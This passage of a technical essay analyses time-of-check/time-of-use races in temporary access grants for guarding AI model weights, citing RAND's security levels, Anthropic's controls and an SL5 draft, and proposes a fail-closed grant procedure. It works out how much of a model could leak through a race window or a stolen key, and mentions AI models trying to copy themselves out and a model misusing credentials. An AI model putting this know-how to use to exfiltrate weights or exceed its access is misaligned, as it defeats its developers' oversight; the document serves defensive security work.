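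| 3 | Server revokes the token and issues a new one | | Revoked |
| 4 | | Server revokes the token again and issues another new one | Revoked |

This is a change-after-check race. By step 4 the token is no longer valid, but the server still relies on its check from step 2. The command that revoked the token selected the record by its number without checking whether the token was already revoked, so it succeeded both times.

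A thief who copied one refresh token could therefore turn it into a separate line of tokens. Each exchange produced a new token that lasted seven days by default, so the thief could keep renewing access indefinitely. The server did not detect the copying, because it did so only if the token was already revoked when it read the record. The race could also happen without a thief, for instance when two browser tabs used the same token or a phone retried a failed request.

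These details come from Better Auth's advisory, which a public database reproduces under MITRE's TOCTOU entry. MITRE's *CVE-2026-53517*, the official record, rates the severity at 8.1 out of 10 and cites the advisory as confirmation. Wiz's *CVE-2026-53517* dates the advisory's first appearance to 31 May 2026, its addition to GitHub's central database to 7 July, and its addition to the US National Vulnerability Database to 15 July. A company that relied on the US database would have learned of the flaw more than six weeks after the advisory first appeared.

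The fix makes the server check and revoke the token in one atomic step, so one request succeeds and the other gets an error. According to the advisory, none of the workarounds closes the race. Shortening a token's life to one minute limits how long a thief can wait between exchanges, but users have to log in more often. Making the user's software send one request at a time prevents accidental races, but a thief doesn't have to use that software.

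Other login systems had the same flaw. Apache's *CVE-2026-50631* describes it in the web services framework CXF, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1035* describes it in the login server Keycloak. Red Hat rated the Keycloak flaw as low severity, perhaps partly because it mattered only where administrators had chosen strict single use and, according to Red Hat, it yielded extra access tokens, which expire. Better Auth's flaw yielded extra refresh tokens, which a thief could keep renewing.

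This suggests that a one-time permission to export weights could fail in the same way. An engineer who redeemed it twice at the same moment would have two open sessions but only one recorded approval. If the egress cap applied to each session separately, the engineer could export the weights at twice the intended rate. Revoking one session would not necessarily end the other.

### AI agents that act on an old view

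An AI agent is a language model with tools for actions such as running commands or clicking on web pages. It usually looks at a file or page, takes time to work out what to do, and then acts. If the file or page changes in the meantime, the agent acts on a version it has not seen.

*Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper, introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks for studying this problem. Its defences combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and merging a check and an action into a single tool. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports that these defences cut the share of flawed runs from 12 to 8 per cent. A rate of 8 per cent might be tolerable for routine tasks but would be a poor result for a system that guards model weights.

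In *Atomicity for Agents* (March 2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source web-browsing agents and found that time-of-check to time-of-use flaws were widespread. On the Forbes website, an advertisement appeared over the spot an agent had decided to click, so the click opened the advertisement. A price could also change after an agent had judged it to be within budget, or a one-time code could expire before the agent entered it.

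An agent cannot freeze a web page while planning, so it cannot check the page and act on it in one atomic step. The team's defence records changes to the page while the agent plans and checks that record just before the agent acts. If a change might matter, the agent stops and the user gets a warning. This shortens the window for a race from several seconds to around 100 milliseconds and adds little delay.

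That is a real improvement, but 100 milliseconds is still more than 3,500 times the median window in runc, where attackers won the race 30 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, since a hostile web page has less control over timing than a program on the same machine. The warning also adds a penalty that the Intel lock lacked, because a page that makes its change too early alerts the user. How well the warning works depends on whether users still heed it after seeing it on ordinary pages that update themselves.

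Rashidi's July 2026 review covers 39 papers on agent security and traces much of what they describe to four underlying mistakes. One is that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". Rashidi finds it in agents that act on outdated files, in tools that an agent approves once and never examines again, and in permissions that outlast the task they were for. The last is closest to a temporary export right that nobody revokes. The grouping is Rashidi's interpretation, but it is useful because researchers studying these problems rarely cite one another.

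The review also describes two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that come closer to a grant-before-check race. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code before the user answered. Until Anthropic fixed the second flaw in version 2.0.65, a malicious project could send out data, including the secret keys that give access to Anthropic's models, before the user confirmed trust. A user who then answered no could cancel the stolen keys and create new ones.

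## How access to model weights is guarded, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have documented races in container software, login servers and AI agents, but no public report is known of a grant-before-check race in a store of model weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers keep many details of their defences secret and might never disclose a race they found and fixed internally. The published documents show where a store would have to grant temporary rights, but they don't describe the order of check and grant in enough detail for an engineer to build the mechanism that grants them.

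### RAND's list of attacks and five levels

Much of the current vocabulary comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to military takeover. The list has no separate entry for timing races. The closest entries are flaws in the access control system's code and incorrectly implemented security policies. An export switch that opens too early could count as either.

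RAND set out five security levels, each based on the attackers that a system should be able to stop. Each level also requires all the controls from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One of the controls on weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | A hardware security key for sensitive actions, needed again after about a minute |
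| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Approval by several people for each full copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that never output the weights |

These are benchmarks, not a formal standard, and RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

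The rules that matter most for temporary grants start at SL3. At this level, nobody has permanent access, and permissions lapse unless renewed. No more than 20 people can copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, such as one for a new data centre, and they fix the number of copies in advance. Sensitive actions "cannot be immediately executed" and must wait for security staff to review them, even if this causes a significant delay. The hypothetical ticket system that granted export rights as soon as a ticket was filed would break this rule.

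SL4 requires at least 24 hours between proposing and submitting a change to the code through which people use the weights, so that an attacker who controls several employees' devices cannot propose and approve one overnight. This wait helps the defender because the change does not take effect until afterward, whereas the wait in the ticket system helped the attacker, who already had the rights.

RAND also asks for independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each should hold even if all the others fail, so a race in one layer should not be enough to lose the weights. By inference, two layers are not independent if the same signal opens both. If a ticket system uses one signal to open both the storage permissions and the network gateway, sending it too early defeats both layers.

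### Anthropic's controls since May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This level is defined in the company's own policy and is not the same as SL3. The security protections include more than 100 controls, and Anthropic says many of them, including dual authorisation, are established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

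Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives enough detail about dual authorisation, which it calls two-party control, to list the steps:

1. An employee who needs access to the weights authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorises it "at the time of the request".
4. The permission lasts for a limited period and then times out automatically.

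This is a temporary grant that a second person must approve and that expires automatically. It makes a single stolen account less useful, because the thief also has to get past the second person.

The other control that directly affects export is an egress cap, a limit on outbound data. Such limits slow down any theft and make a large transfer stand out so that security systems can block it. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and considered them more experimental than its other controls. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make theft before detection very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. To build them, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

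Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on weights. Its descriptions of some controls give more detail than the 2025 documents about what a person can do with a right after getting it. Privileged cloud accounts have to authenticate again every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. Another control stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. These last two would presumably limit the damage if access were granted too early, as long as they stayed in force during the grant.

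Anthropic withheld part of the entry on dual authorisation for public safety reasons, so the company may have decided more than it has published. The list may also have changed since February. On 14 August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported a newer, 186-page edition.

ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request time-limited access to them. This includes the engineer in the ticket example, so ASL-3 does not cover that engineer's misuse of a temporary grant, while RAND's SL3 covers insiders in general. A race would still matter under ASL-3, because a criminal group that stole such an engineer's account would be within its scope and could file the same request.

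### Dual authorisation in the SL5 draft

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues builds on RAND's highest security level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, years of time and up to $1 billion. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so the draft describes plans rather than anyone's current practice.

Even people with legitimate access to its weight enclaves can run only software that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, so a researcher could not improvise a short program to copy the weights out. Experiments written by AI models run in confined environments outside the enclaves.

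Under dual authorisation, each organisation decides which commands need two approvals, with emphasis on those involving protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. At least one approver for operations on weights must be a custodian, someone in the most heavily vetted of five staff tiers. Thiergart and colleagues say the second approver is especially important because private companies cannot vet staff well enough to rule out a sophisticated spy.

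The draft allows two ways of enforcing the rule, which carry different risks of a race. With split knowledge, each person holds only part of a secret, and nobody can use the right until both have contributed their parts. With an approval workflow, software collects the two approvals and then opens access. A programming mistake in the workflow could presumably open access when someone files the request or after the first approval. Split knowledge is less prone to this mistake because the first person cannot reach the missing part. However, it does not ensure that access ends, since someone might keep the assembled secret.

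The draft's acknowledgements include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Vijay Bolina, who formerly held that role at Google DeepMind, and four people at Anthropic. Thiergart and colleagues warn that being listed does not mean endorsing the whole document. The names also do not show which controls OpenAI or Google DeepMind use, so the draft cannot replace an account by either company.

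### Where a temporary grant would arise

Dual authorisation at Anthropic creates a temporary grant whenever an employee gets access to weights. Under RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), copying the full weights to another site also creates one. Saving newly trained weights requires a temporary grant too.

For SL4, RAND suggests an egress cap that limits the data leaving in a year to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 per cent. At that rate, an authorised copy of the full weights would take 20 years to send. The developer therefore has to lift the cap for the transfer or send the copy by another route, such as the encrypted physical media in the SL5 draft. Lifting the cap removes the developer's strongest everyday protection against bulk theft while an export right is active. A race in the switch that lifts the cap would therefore be more serious than one in most other switches.

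Exceptions can have the same effect. In May 2025 Anthropic was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but did not say which controls were affected. Any company with so many new controls would probably have some exceptions at first. But if someone opens an exception for an urgent job and forgets to close it, a grant meant to be temporary stays in force indefinitely. RAND warns about software that lets a user force a change through without the second approval, and about people who can edit the files directly instead of using the system that requires that approval.

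### What the documents leave open

The table compares the published rules on three points that decide whether either kind of race is possible.

| | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's dual authorisation | Dual authorisation in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does approval come before access? | Yes, sensitive actions wait for a security review | Implied by the wording | Implied, since two people must approve before a command runs |
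| What do the approvers approve? | Each full copy and the number of copies | An employee's access for a limited period, with a stated reason | Left to each organisation |
| When does access end? | When nobody renews the permission | At an automatic time-out | No fixed time, but warning signs about a person lead to suspension |

All the documents suggest that approval comes before access. Anthropic's phrase "at the time of the request" could in theory describe a second person who approves while access is already on, but this is unlikely because the next sentence refers to permission "when granted". However, these documents only set out rules, and a race is a fault in how a system carries out its rules, as it was in Intel's firmware lock. The published descriptions of dual authorisation leave out what the enforcement point does while it waits for approval, and whether it fails closed.

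Approval also depends on the approver paying attention. Anthropic found that when its employees reviewed commands proposed by Claude Code, the review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. The company thought this was probably because reviewers hardly ever see anything malicious and grow less cautious. Those were routine programming commands, and people probably take more care over requests for weights. Still, the finding suggests that a second approver who has seen hundreds of harmless requests could also grow less cautious and approve a bad one, even if the check and the use happened in the right order.

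Whether a change-after-check race is possible depends on exactly what the second person approves. If a developer approves a person for a period, it has not approved any particular transfer. The employee could give a true reason, receive permission and then do something else with it, without anyone editing a ticket as in the earlier example. RAND's rule for full copies is tighter because it fixes the number of copies and keeps them inside the developer's access control system. Approving every action separately would be tighter still, but a reviewer who sees only one small export at a time could approve the whole model in pieces. This is an inference from Thiergart and colleagues, who describe attacks on AI chips that combine several individually authorised operations to get data out.

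The documents give the least detail about how access is withdrawn. An automatic time-out limits how long a forgotten right stays active, but the published description does not specify whether it also stops a transfer that is already running. The same is unclear for the hourly authentication rule. If an attacker steals a privileged session at a random moment, the session has on average half an hour left before the next check. That may be long enough for a large transfer, and a running transfer could continue past the check if it applies only to new requests.

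In 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access path had been open for several weeks. This was not a grant-before-check race, and nobody took model weights, but the incident suggests that for some unauthorised access, the time taken to detect it matters far more than the time taken to revoke it.

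### How much data fits through a window

The amount an attacker can export through an open switch is at most

data = speed of the link × length of the window

Suppose a developer's model takes up 1 terabyte and the link out of the store carries 50 gigabytes a second, 40 times as fast as the link in the earlier ticket example. Suppose also that there is no egress cap and the attacker uses the link's full speed from the start.

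| Window | Data exported | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 28 microseconds, about the median Naeem and Henry measured for runc | 1.4 megabytes | 0.00014% |
| 1 second | 50 gigabytes | 5% |
| 20 seconds | 1 terabyte | All of it |
| 1 minute | 3 terabytes | All of it, three times over |

A one-minute delay in withdrawing a refused right therefore leaves more than enough time to copy the whole model, though an administrator might consider a minute prompt. The 41-minute window in the ticket example would allow more than 120 copies.

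The same formula shows how low an egress cap has to be if the defence depends on someone noticing the theft. The time it takes to export the model must be longer than the time it takes to notice and stop it, so

cap < size of the model ÷ response time

The cap for this model has to stay below about 11.6 megabytes a second if the security team needs up to 24 hours, or about 1.7 megabytes a second if the team needs a week. Compression reduces the amount of data an attacker has to move, so the actual cap should be lower than these figures.

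### The objection that weights are too large

A race in a weight store may matter little, because the weights may be far too large to copy out in the brief time it allows. Defenders already rely on the weights' size. Anthropic says that egress limits turn it into a security advantage, and RAND assumed that frontier models would keep growing.

The objection is right for bulk export through a very short window. In the illustration, only about one part in 700,000 of the model could leave in 28 microseconds, and even this estimate is optimistic for the attacker. Light in an optical fibre travels less than 6 kilometres in that time. Many transfer programs wait for a reply from the destination before sending data, and a destination more than about 3 kilometres away could not reply to them before the window closed.

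Output limits extend the protection to much longer windows. RAND gives the example of a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, which would need about 285 years to output 1 terabyte. The protection is weaker when many people have an allowance. RAND also suggests that up to, say, 50 approved researchers could each have an account that receives 1 gigabyte of output a month. If all 50 worked together, or one attacker controlled all the accounts, they could export 1 terabyte in 20 months. The limit is still useful because this theft would require a large conspiracy and a long failure of monitoring.

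The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues side with the first group but don't set specific limits. They say their own cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary, and that the developer otherwise needs other controls.

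The objection is weak if the window is long, as it often will be in a grant-before-check race. In runc, the window is the time between two neighbouring lines of code. In a weight store, it might last minutes or hours, because a human has to review the request or because access is slow to be withdrawn. Even a few milliseconds can be enough to start a long transfer, if withdrawing access leaves existing connections running.

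An attacker can also make up for short windows by repeating the attack. At 1.4 megabytes per export, taking the whole model would require about 714,000 successful attempts. At one attempt a second and the 30 per cent success rate that Naeem and Henry measured for runc, this would take just under four weeks. It would also produce more than a million failed requests, which should trigger an alarm if the store counts them. RAND recommends adding up a user's suspicious queries to a model across many small sessions, and the same method would work for export requests.

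Software can file millions of requests, which nobody would do by hand. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that try to copy themselves out of a developer's systems as a distinct kind of insider threat, although their first draft has no measures specific to it. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had, very rarely, used credentials in ways its users had not intended. Neither document describes a model exploiting a race, so it is an inference that an AI agent with an account could react to a gap of a second or less that a person would miss.

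The large size of model weights doesn't protect them from an attacker who steals the encryption key instead. SL2 requires developers to encrypt stored weights with keys of at least 256 bits. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so more than 40,000 of them could be copied out in the shortest window in the table, and one would fit under any realistic egress cap. The thief would still need the encrypted weights, but might find them somewhere less carefully guarded, such as in a backup or on a drive being moved to another site. If a developer put its slowest and strictest checks on the weights and a quicker check on the keys, the weights could still be stolen this way. One of RAND's two SL5 designs avoids the problem by keeping both the weights and the keys inside devices that cannot output them.

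RAND left tampering with weights out of its scope, but Anthropic's June framework (2026) counts both theft of weights and malicious changes to them as critical safety incidents. An attacker with brief write access would not need to replace the whole file. By inference, changing the few bytes that specify which version the system loads could be enough, if a doctored version were already in the store. This would resemble the old Unix attacks in which the attacker left the files alone and changed which file a name pointed to.

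The developer may be able to catch such a change before it does harm. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping a protected reference copy of all the software that guards the weights and frequently comparing the copies in use against it. RAND notes that developers could extend this method to protect the system's integrity more broadly. For weights, the comparison would have to include the record of which version is current and happen before the system loads a new version.

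## Software designs that finish the check before the grant, and their costs

The published rules for guarding weights let each developer decide the order of events inside the system. The procedure below is one possible order for a temporary grant. It combines fixes that engineers already use for files, login tokens and access lists, but it is an inference that they can be applied together to model weights.

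The procedure relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Approving a hash therefore means approving one exact file, whatever its name or location.

### The grant procedure

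1. Deny by default. The enforcement point blocks every write and export for which it has no valid grant. Filing a request changes nothing there, which removes the grant-before-check race.
2. Fix the object. The system copies the weights to a sealed area where no user can write, then computes the copy's hash. This removes the change-after-check race in which someone swaps or edits the file after its approval.
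3. Fix the terms. The system puts the file's hash, the direction (write or export), the destination, a byte limit and an expiry time into one record, and hashes that too. An engineer who edits the destination later, as in the ticket example, creates a new record without approvals. This removes the change-after-check race on the ticket.
4. Collect approvals. Two people each sign the record's hash with their own cryptographic key. Nobody can move their signatures to another request, which removes the race in which an attacker swaps requests between approval and use.
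5. Issue a single-use grant. The decision point creates a numbered grant and marks it "unused", but only after verifying both signatures. This removes the grant-before-check race in which access opens after the first of two approvals.
6. Use up the grant. In one atomic step, the enforcement point confirms that the grant is unused, unexpired and uncancelled, and marks it "used". If two requests present it together, one fails. This removes the double-redemption race.
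7. Carry out only the approved action. The enforcement point sends the sealed copy to the recorded destination, counts the bytes, and cuts the connection at the byte limit or the expiry time. This removes the window in which a running transfer outlives its permission.
8. Close on any error. A missing reply, a bad signature or a crash leaves the right off. This removes the window that an attacker could create by stalling a reviewer or overloading a server.

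The enforcement point has to mark the grant as used before it opens the connection. If it crashes between the two steps, the grant is wasted and the approvers have to sign again, which is inconvenient but safe. If it opened the connection first, a crash could leave a transfer running under a grant that still counts as unused.

A network name can later point to a different machine, just as a file name can later point to a different file, so the record should identify the receiving machine by its cryptographic key.

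The procedure does not help if both approvers agree to a bad request, or if an attacker controls the enforcement point's own software.

### Holding on to the file that passed

A program that checks the sealed copy by name and then opens it by name could bring back the old Unix race. Linux 5.6 added a better call, *openat2(2)*. The program supplies a trusted directory, a path, and rules for following the path. One rule makes the call fail if any part of the path leads outside the directory, and another refuses symbolic links. The kernel applies the rules during the lookup and returns a file descriptor, so a later change to the name doesn't affect which file the program has open.

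If someone moves directories during the lookup and the kernel cannot rule out an escape, the call fails with an error, and the program can try again.

Dean and Hu proved that no sequence of Unix calls could prevent the race, but they assumed that no single call both checks a user's rights and opens the file. openat2 is only partly such a call, because it restricts where a path leads but not whose files the program may read. For files that belong to the user, MITRE recommends that a privileged program take on the user's identity before accessing them, so that the kernel checks the user's rights as part of the operation. MITRE's most basic advice is to leave out the separate check, since it gives a false sense of security.

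These repairs take little computing time but need care. The standard C library on most Linux systems has no ready-made function for openat2, so programmers have to call the kernel directly. Refusing every symbolic link can also break a working system if an update replaces a directory with a link. The manual page therefore recommends making the rule optional unless it serves a specific security purpose, which it would in a weight store. A call that checks and opens in one step can also have bugs, as FreeBSD's first version of the directory rule did. The bug made the rule effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 introduced a replacement.

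Mounting a folder needs a separate fix because the older mount() call accepts only names, which made the runc race possible. Naeem and Henry point out that a library cannot prevent this race by returning a checked path as text, since an attacker can change the folders before the program uses the path. Linux now has mount calls that accept descriptors, such as *move_mount(2)*, so a container program can open the source and destination, check them, and mount the objects it has open. The container program crun gets a similar result with the older call by opening the destination under openat2's rules and passing mount() a special path that leads to the open descriptor.

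A descriptor fixes which file the program uses, but anyone who can write to that file can still change the weights after the check. A weight store therefore also needs the seal and the hash.

### Sending the copy that the approvers saw

The order of copying, sealing and hashing matters because if the system hashes the original before copying it, someone can alter the original in between, and the approvers sign a hash that does not match the copy. Intel's firmware module for the flash chip had a similar flaw because it copied a request but then checked the shared original.

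Suppose two people approve the export of a small model, and the transfer program then fetches the file from the main store by name. An attacker could put the developer's strongest model under that name. Hashing the file at the destination would reveal the swap only after the strongest model had left.

Even a hash computed during the transfer comes too late, because it is complete only after the last byte has passed. The system can avoid this by dividing the file into pieces, hashing each one, and having the approvers sign a hash of the whole list of hashes. The enforcement point then verifies each piece before releasing it. A 1-terabyte model divides into 15,625 pieces of 64 megabytes, and the list takes up only 500 kilobytes.

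Encryption should come before hashing. If the approvers sign the hash of an unencrypted file and the system encrypts it on the way out, the enforcement point cannot match the outgoing bytes to the approval. Hashing the encrypted file solves this, but nobody can tell from an encrypted file which model it contains, so a trusted packing program would have to record which model is inside before the approvers sign. The encrypted drive that Thiergart and colleagues require for large transfers could serve as the sealed copy, provided somebody checks its contents again before it leaves the building.

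Some stores never overwrite a file and look up each one by its hash. Their files are already sealed, so the system can skip the extra copy.

### Using up a grant exactly once

The atomic step that uses up a grant is a compare-and-swap, which changes a value only if it still has the value the program expects. Processors have instructions for this, and databases offer the same thing as a conditional update:

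```
change grant 4071 from "unused" to "used",
    but only if it is still "unused" and its expiry time is in the future
if exactly one record changed: start the transfer
otherwise: refuse
```

The vulnerable version of Better Auth lacked such a condition. When the condition is present, the database puts simultaneous requests in order, and only the first succeeds. Cancelling a grant works the same way. If an approver withdraws consent just as the engineer redeems the grant, either the cancellation or the redemption succeeds, and the record shows which.

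This works only if there is one record. If a developer has gateways at three sites and each checks its own copy of the grant list, an engineer might redeem the same grant at all three before the copies sync. The developer can keep a single authoritative record and refuse exports when a gateway cannot reach it. A simpler fix is to name the gateway in the grant, so no other gateway will accept it.

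### Writing to a separate copy

A training run has to write its results somewhere, and nobody can approve the hash of weights that do not exist yet. Staging solves this by letting the run write early to a place where the write does no harm:

1. The training program writes the new weights to an empty staging area. No running model loads weights from there.
2. When it finishes, the system removes its write access and waits for any queued writes to end.
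3. The system hashes the new weights and tests them.
4. Two people approve a change from the current version's hash to the new one.
5. A compare-and-swap updates one small reference, which records the hash of the current version.
6. Each server loads the version with that hash and verifies it before use.

Jiang and colleagues list this kind of commit, in which other programs never read a half-finished update, among the standard defences in operating systems. A server that loads the model through a reference gets either the complete old version or the complete new one. Overwriting the old file in place would take 20 seconds for a 1-terabyte model at 50 gigabytes a second, and a server that started during that time might load a mixture of old and new weights.

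The approval should name the old hash as well as the new one. Suppose two people approve replacing version 7 with version 8, but the job stalls and a colleague installs version 9. When the job resumes, its compare-and-swap fails because the current hash no longer matches version 7. Without that check, the job would overwrite version 9 with version 8.

Staging moves the risk to the 32-byte reference, so changing that reference requires its own single-use grant. Keeping version 7 for a while uses storage but lets the developer switch back to it.

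### Old permissions and new content

A grant also depends on the rights of the person using it. An engineer who loses export rights at noon should not be able to redeem a grant at 12:01, but large systems keep copies of their access lists on many servers, and a change takes time to reach them all.

Google built a system called Zanzibar to control access to Drive, Photos, YouTube and other services. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar* (2019), reported that it held more than 2 trillion access rules, with full copies in more than 30 locations. They describe what they call the "new enemy" problem:

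1. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document.
2. Alice asks Charlie to add new text to it.
3. Bob opens the document. A server with an old copy of the list lets him read the new text.

Alice added the text after Bob lost access to the document, so checking his request against even a slightly old list could let him read text he was never allowed to see. By inference, a weight store could have the same problem if a developer removed a departing engineer from the export list and saved a new model, and the store then checked the engineer's request against an old list.

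Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie. Just before a service saves new content, it checks with Zanzibar whether the user may make the change. If so, the reply includes a token with a timestamp later than every earlier change to the access lists. The service stores the token with the content in one atomic write. When somebody tries to read that content, the service sends the token to Zanzibar, which must use lists at least as recent as the timestamp. In the example, the token stored with Charlie's new text dates from after Bob's removal, so no server may use the old list to decide whether Bob can read it.

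Always using the newest list would be simpler, but Pang and colleagues rejected it because servers would have to consult other regions for every check, which would make the service slower and less reliable. With tokens, most checks can use a nearby copy of the list.

The token prevents new content from being checked against an older access list, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is current. If the weights were last saved a week ago and the engineer lost access a minute ago, a week-old token would allow a check against a list from before the removal. For changes to content, Zanzibar skips the token and uses the latest lists. A weight store should do the same for exports, which are rare enough that the extra delay doesn't matter.

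The table shows the response times, in milliseconds, that Pang and colleagues measured over a week in December 2018. A check is fresh if its token is less than 10 seconds old.

| Operation | Half finish within | 95% finish within | 99% finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against older data | 3.0 | 9.46 | 15.0 |
| Check against fresh data | 2.86 | 60.0 | 76.3 |
| Change to an access list | 127 | 233 | 401 |

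A check against fresh data typically takes as long as one against older data. It is slower only when a server has to fetch newer data from another region. Using up a grant changes a record, so the bottom row better indicates how long that step takes. Even a slow check followed by a slow change would take about half a second, which is trivial compared with a 20-second transfer.

Failing closed also seems practical with a system as reliable as Zanzibar, which was available more than 99.999 per cent of the time over three years, with less than two minutes of worldwide downtime per quarter. A developer's own, much smaller system may not match that record, though it also handles far fewer requests.

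### How slowly cloud services withdraw access

Many systems grant rights temporarily by adding a permission and removing it afterwards. Recent measurements show why this is risky. The table's last column applies each delay to a 1-terabyte model and a 50-gigabyte-per-second link. Nobody has measured these delays on a weight store, so that column is an inference.

| Change | Delay before it takes full effect | Share of the model that could leave |
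|---|---|---|
| Restricting an AWS user | About 4 seconds | 20% |
| Deleting a Google service account key | About 5 seconds | 25% |
| Disabling a Microsoft Azure user | 9 to 14 seconds | 45% to 70% |
| Deleting a newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | All of it |
| Changing a Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or more | All of it |
| Deleting a Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes | All of it |
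| Changing a Google group's members | Several minutes, possibly hours | All of it |

The AWS figure is from Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*. The Azure figures are from Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, which reports a few tests by one person. The times for policies and groups are Google's own estimates, from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*.

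Leon measured the three kinds of key in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials with ordinary API keys, Leon deleted a key and then sent three to five requests a second until none succeeded. The keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes. Access faded unevenly because some of Google's servers registered the deletion before others, so an attacker who is refused may succeed by trying again. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5 per cent in another.

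Google tells users on the deletion screen that a deleted key can no longer make requests. When Leon reported the delay, Google closed the report as "won't fix", apparently because it regards slow propagation as a known property of the system. That is a weak defence, because Google's service account keys stop working in about 5 seconds at the same scale.

According to Google Cloud, adding someone to a group generally takes effect sooner than removing them. A temporary grant made through group membership may therefore start promptly but end late.

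AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to keep permission changes out of the critical parts of their applications, and to verify that a change has spread before anything depends on it. A weight store can follow this advice by permanently giving export permission to the gateway's account and to no one else. The gateway acts only on a valid single-use grant. When the transfer ends, there is no permission to withdraw and no message to send to other servers. But the gateway's account becomes very valuable to an attacker, so the developer has to guard that one machine better than any engineer's laptop.

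### A budget for 1 terabyte

The budget below is for one export of a 1-terabyte model. The permission time is based on measurements by Pang and colleagues. The other figures are assumptions that a developer would replace with its own.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Making the sealed copy | 50 gigabytes a second | 20 seconds |
| Reading and hashing the copy | 25 processor cores, 2 gigabytes a second each | 20 seconds |
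| Final permission check and use of the grant | Slow cases in Zanzibar | About 0.5 seconds |
| Storing the second copy | One week at $25 per terabyte per month | About $6 |
| Approvers' time | Two people, 15 minutes each, at $150 an hour | $75 |

The machines add about 41 seconds to a transfer that takes at least 20 seconds. Hashing on a single core would take 500 seconds, but the system hashes the pieces separately, so the work is easy to split across cores. The enforcement point can verify the pieces as it sends them, so verification adds processor work but little time. A slower disk or link would lengthen every step except the permission check.

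The approvers account for more than 90 per cent of the $81 cost and nearly all the delay, since a request might wait hours for two qualified people to read it. Faster hardware would barely reduce either, so a developer that finds the procedure too slow should first look at which approvers are on call.

GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. If a theft cost the developer that much, an $81 procedure would pay for itself by preventing one theft in about 960,000 transfers. If each delay also cost $10,000 in idle staff and machines, the procedure would have to prevent one theft in about 7,700 transfers. These comparisons are rough, and the harm from stolen weights could be far greater than the cost of training them. Still, the expense seems justified for full copies of a valuable model.

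### One check per transfer or one per read

The enforcement point could check permission at every read instead of only once. If it reads the model in 1-megabyte blocks, a 1-terabyte transfer needs a million checks. Run one after another at 3 milliseconds each, they would take 50 minutes. Checks against fresh data would take longer, because the slowest 5 per cent alone would take at least another 50 minutes.

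The system could run many checks at once, but to keep up with a 20-second transfer it would need to run 50,000 a second, a little over 1 per cent of the peak load that Zanzibar handled for all of Google's services. That is possible but excessive for one file.

Repeated checks can stop a transfer after somebody revokes the permission. How quickly they do so depends on two delays:

data sent after revocation ≤ speed × (time between checks + age of the permission data)

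Using current permission data can reduce the loss after a revocation much more than checking more often. Suppose the data is 4 seconds old and the link carries 50 gigabytes a second. With a check every gigabyte, up to 201 gigabytes could leave after the revocation. Checking every megabyte would lower that only to about 200 gigabytes and require a thousand times as many checks. If each check used current data, checking every gigabyte would limit the loss to about 1 gigabyte, plus whatever left during the check itself.

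For an approved transfer, one full check at the start and a stop command sent directly to the gateway seem sufficient. The grant fixes the file, the destination and the number of bytes, so later checks help only if the approval turns out to be a mistake. Checking every gigabyte is a reasonable addition for the most valuable models, since a thousand checks at the typical speed add about 3 seconds.

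Checking every read makes even less sense for a model in use. A running model rereads large parts of its weights for each token it produces, and waiting for a permission server each time would make it far too slow. The sensible time for a software check is when the model's server loads the weights.

### Short expiry and monitoring

A simpler design gives engineers access on request, monitors it for misuse, and ends it after a few minutes. Nobody waits for an approver, and the system needs no second copy. Expiry has a technical advantage over revocation because every gateway can check the expiry time against its own clock instead of waiting for a message. It also limits the damage from stolen credentials and forgotten grants, which are probably more common than carefully timed attacks.

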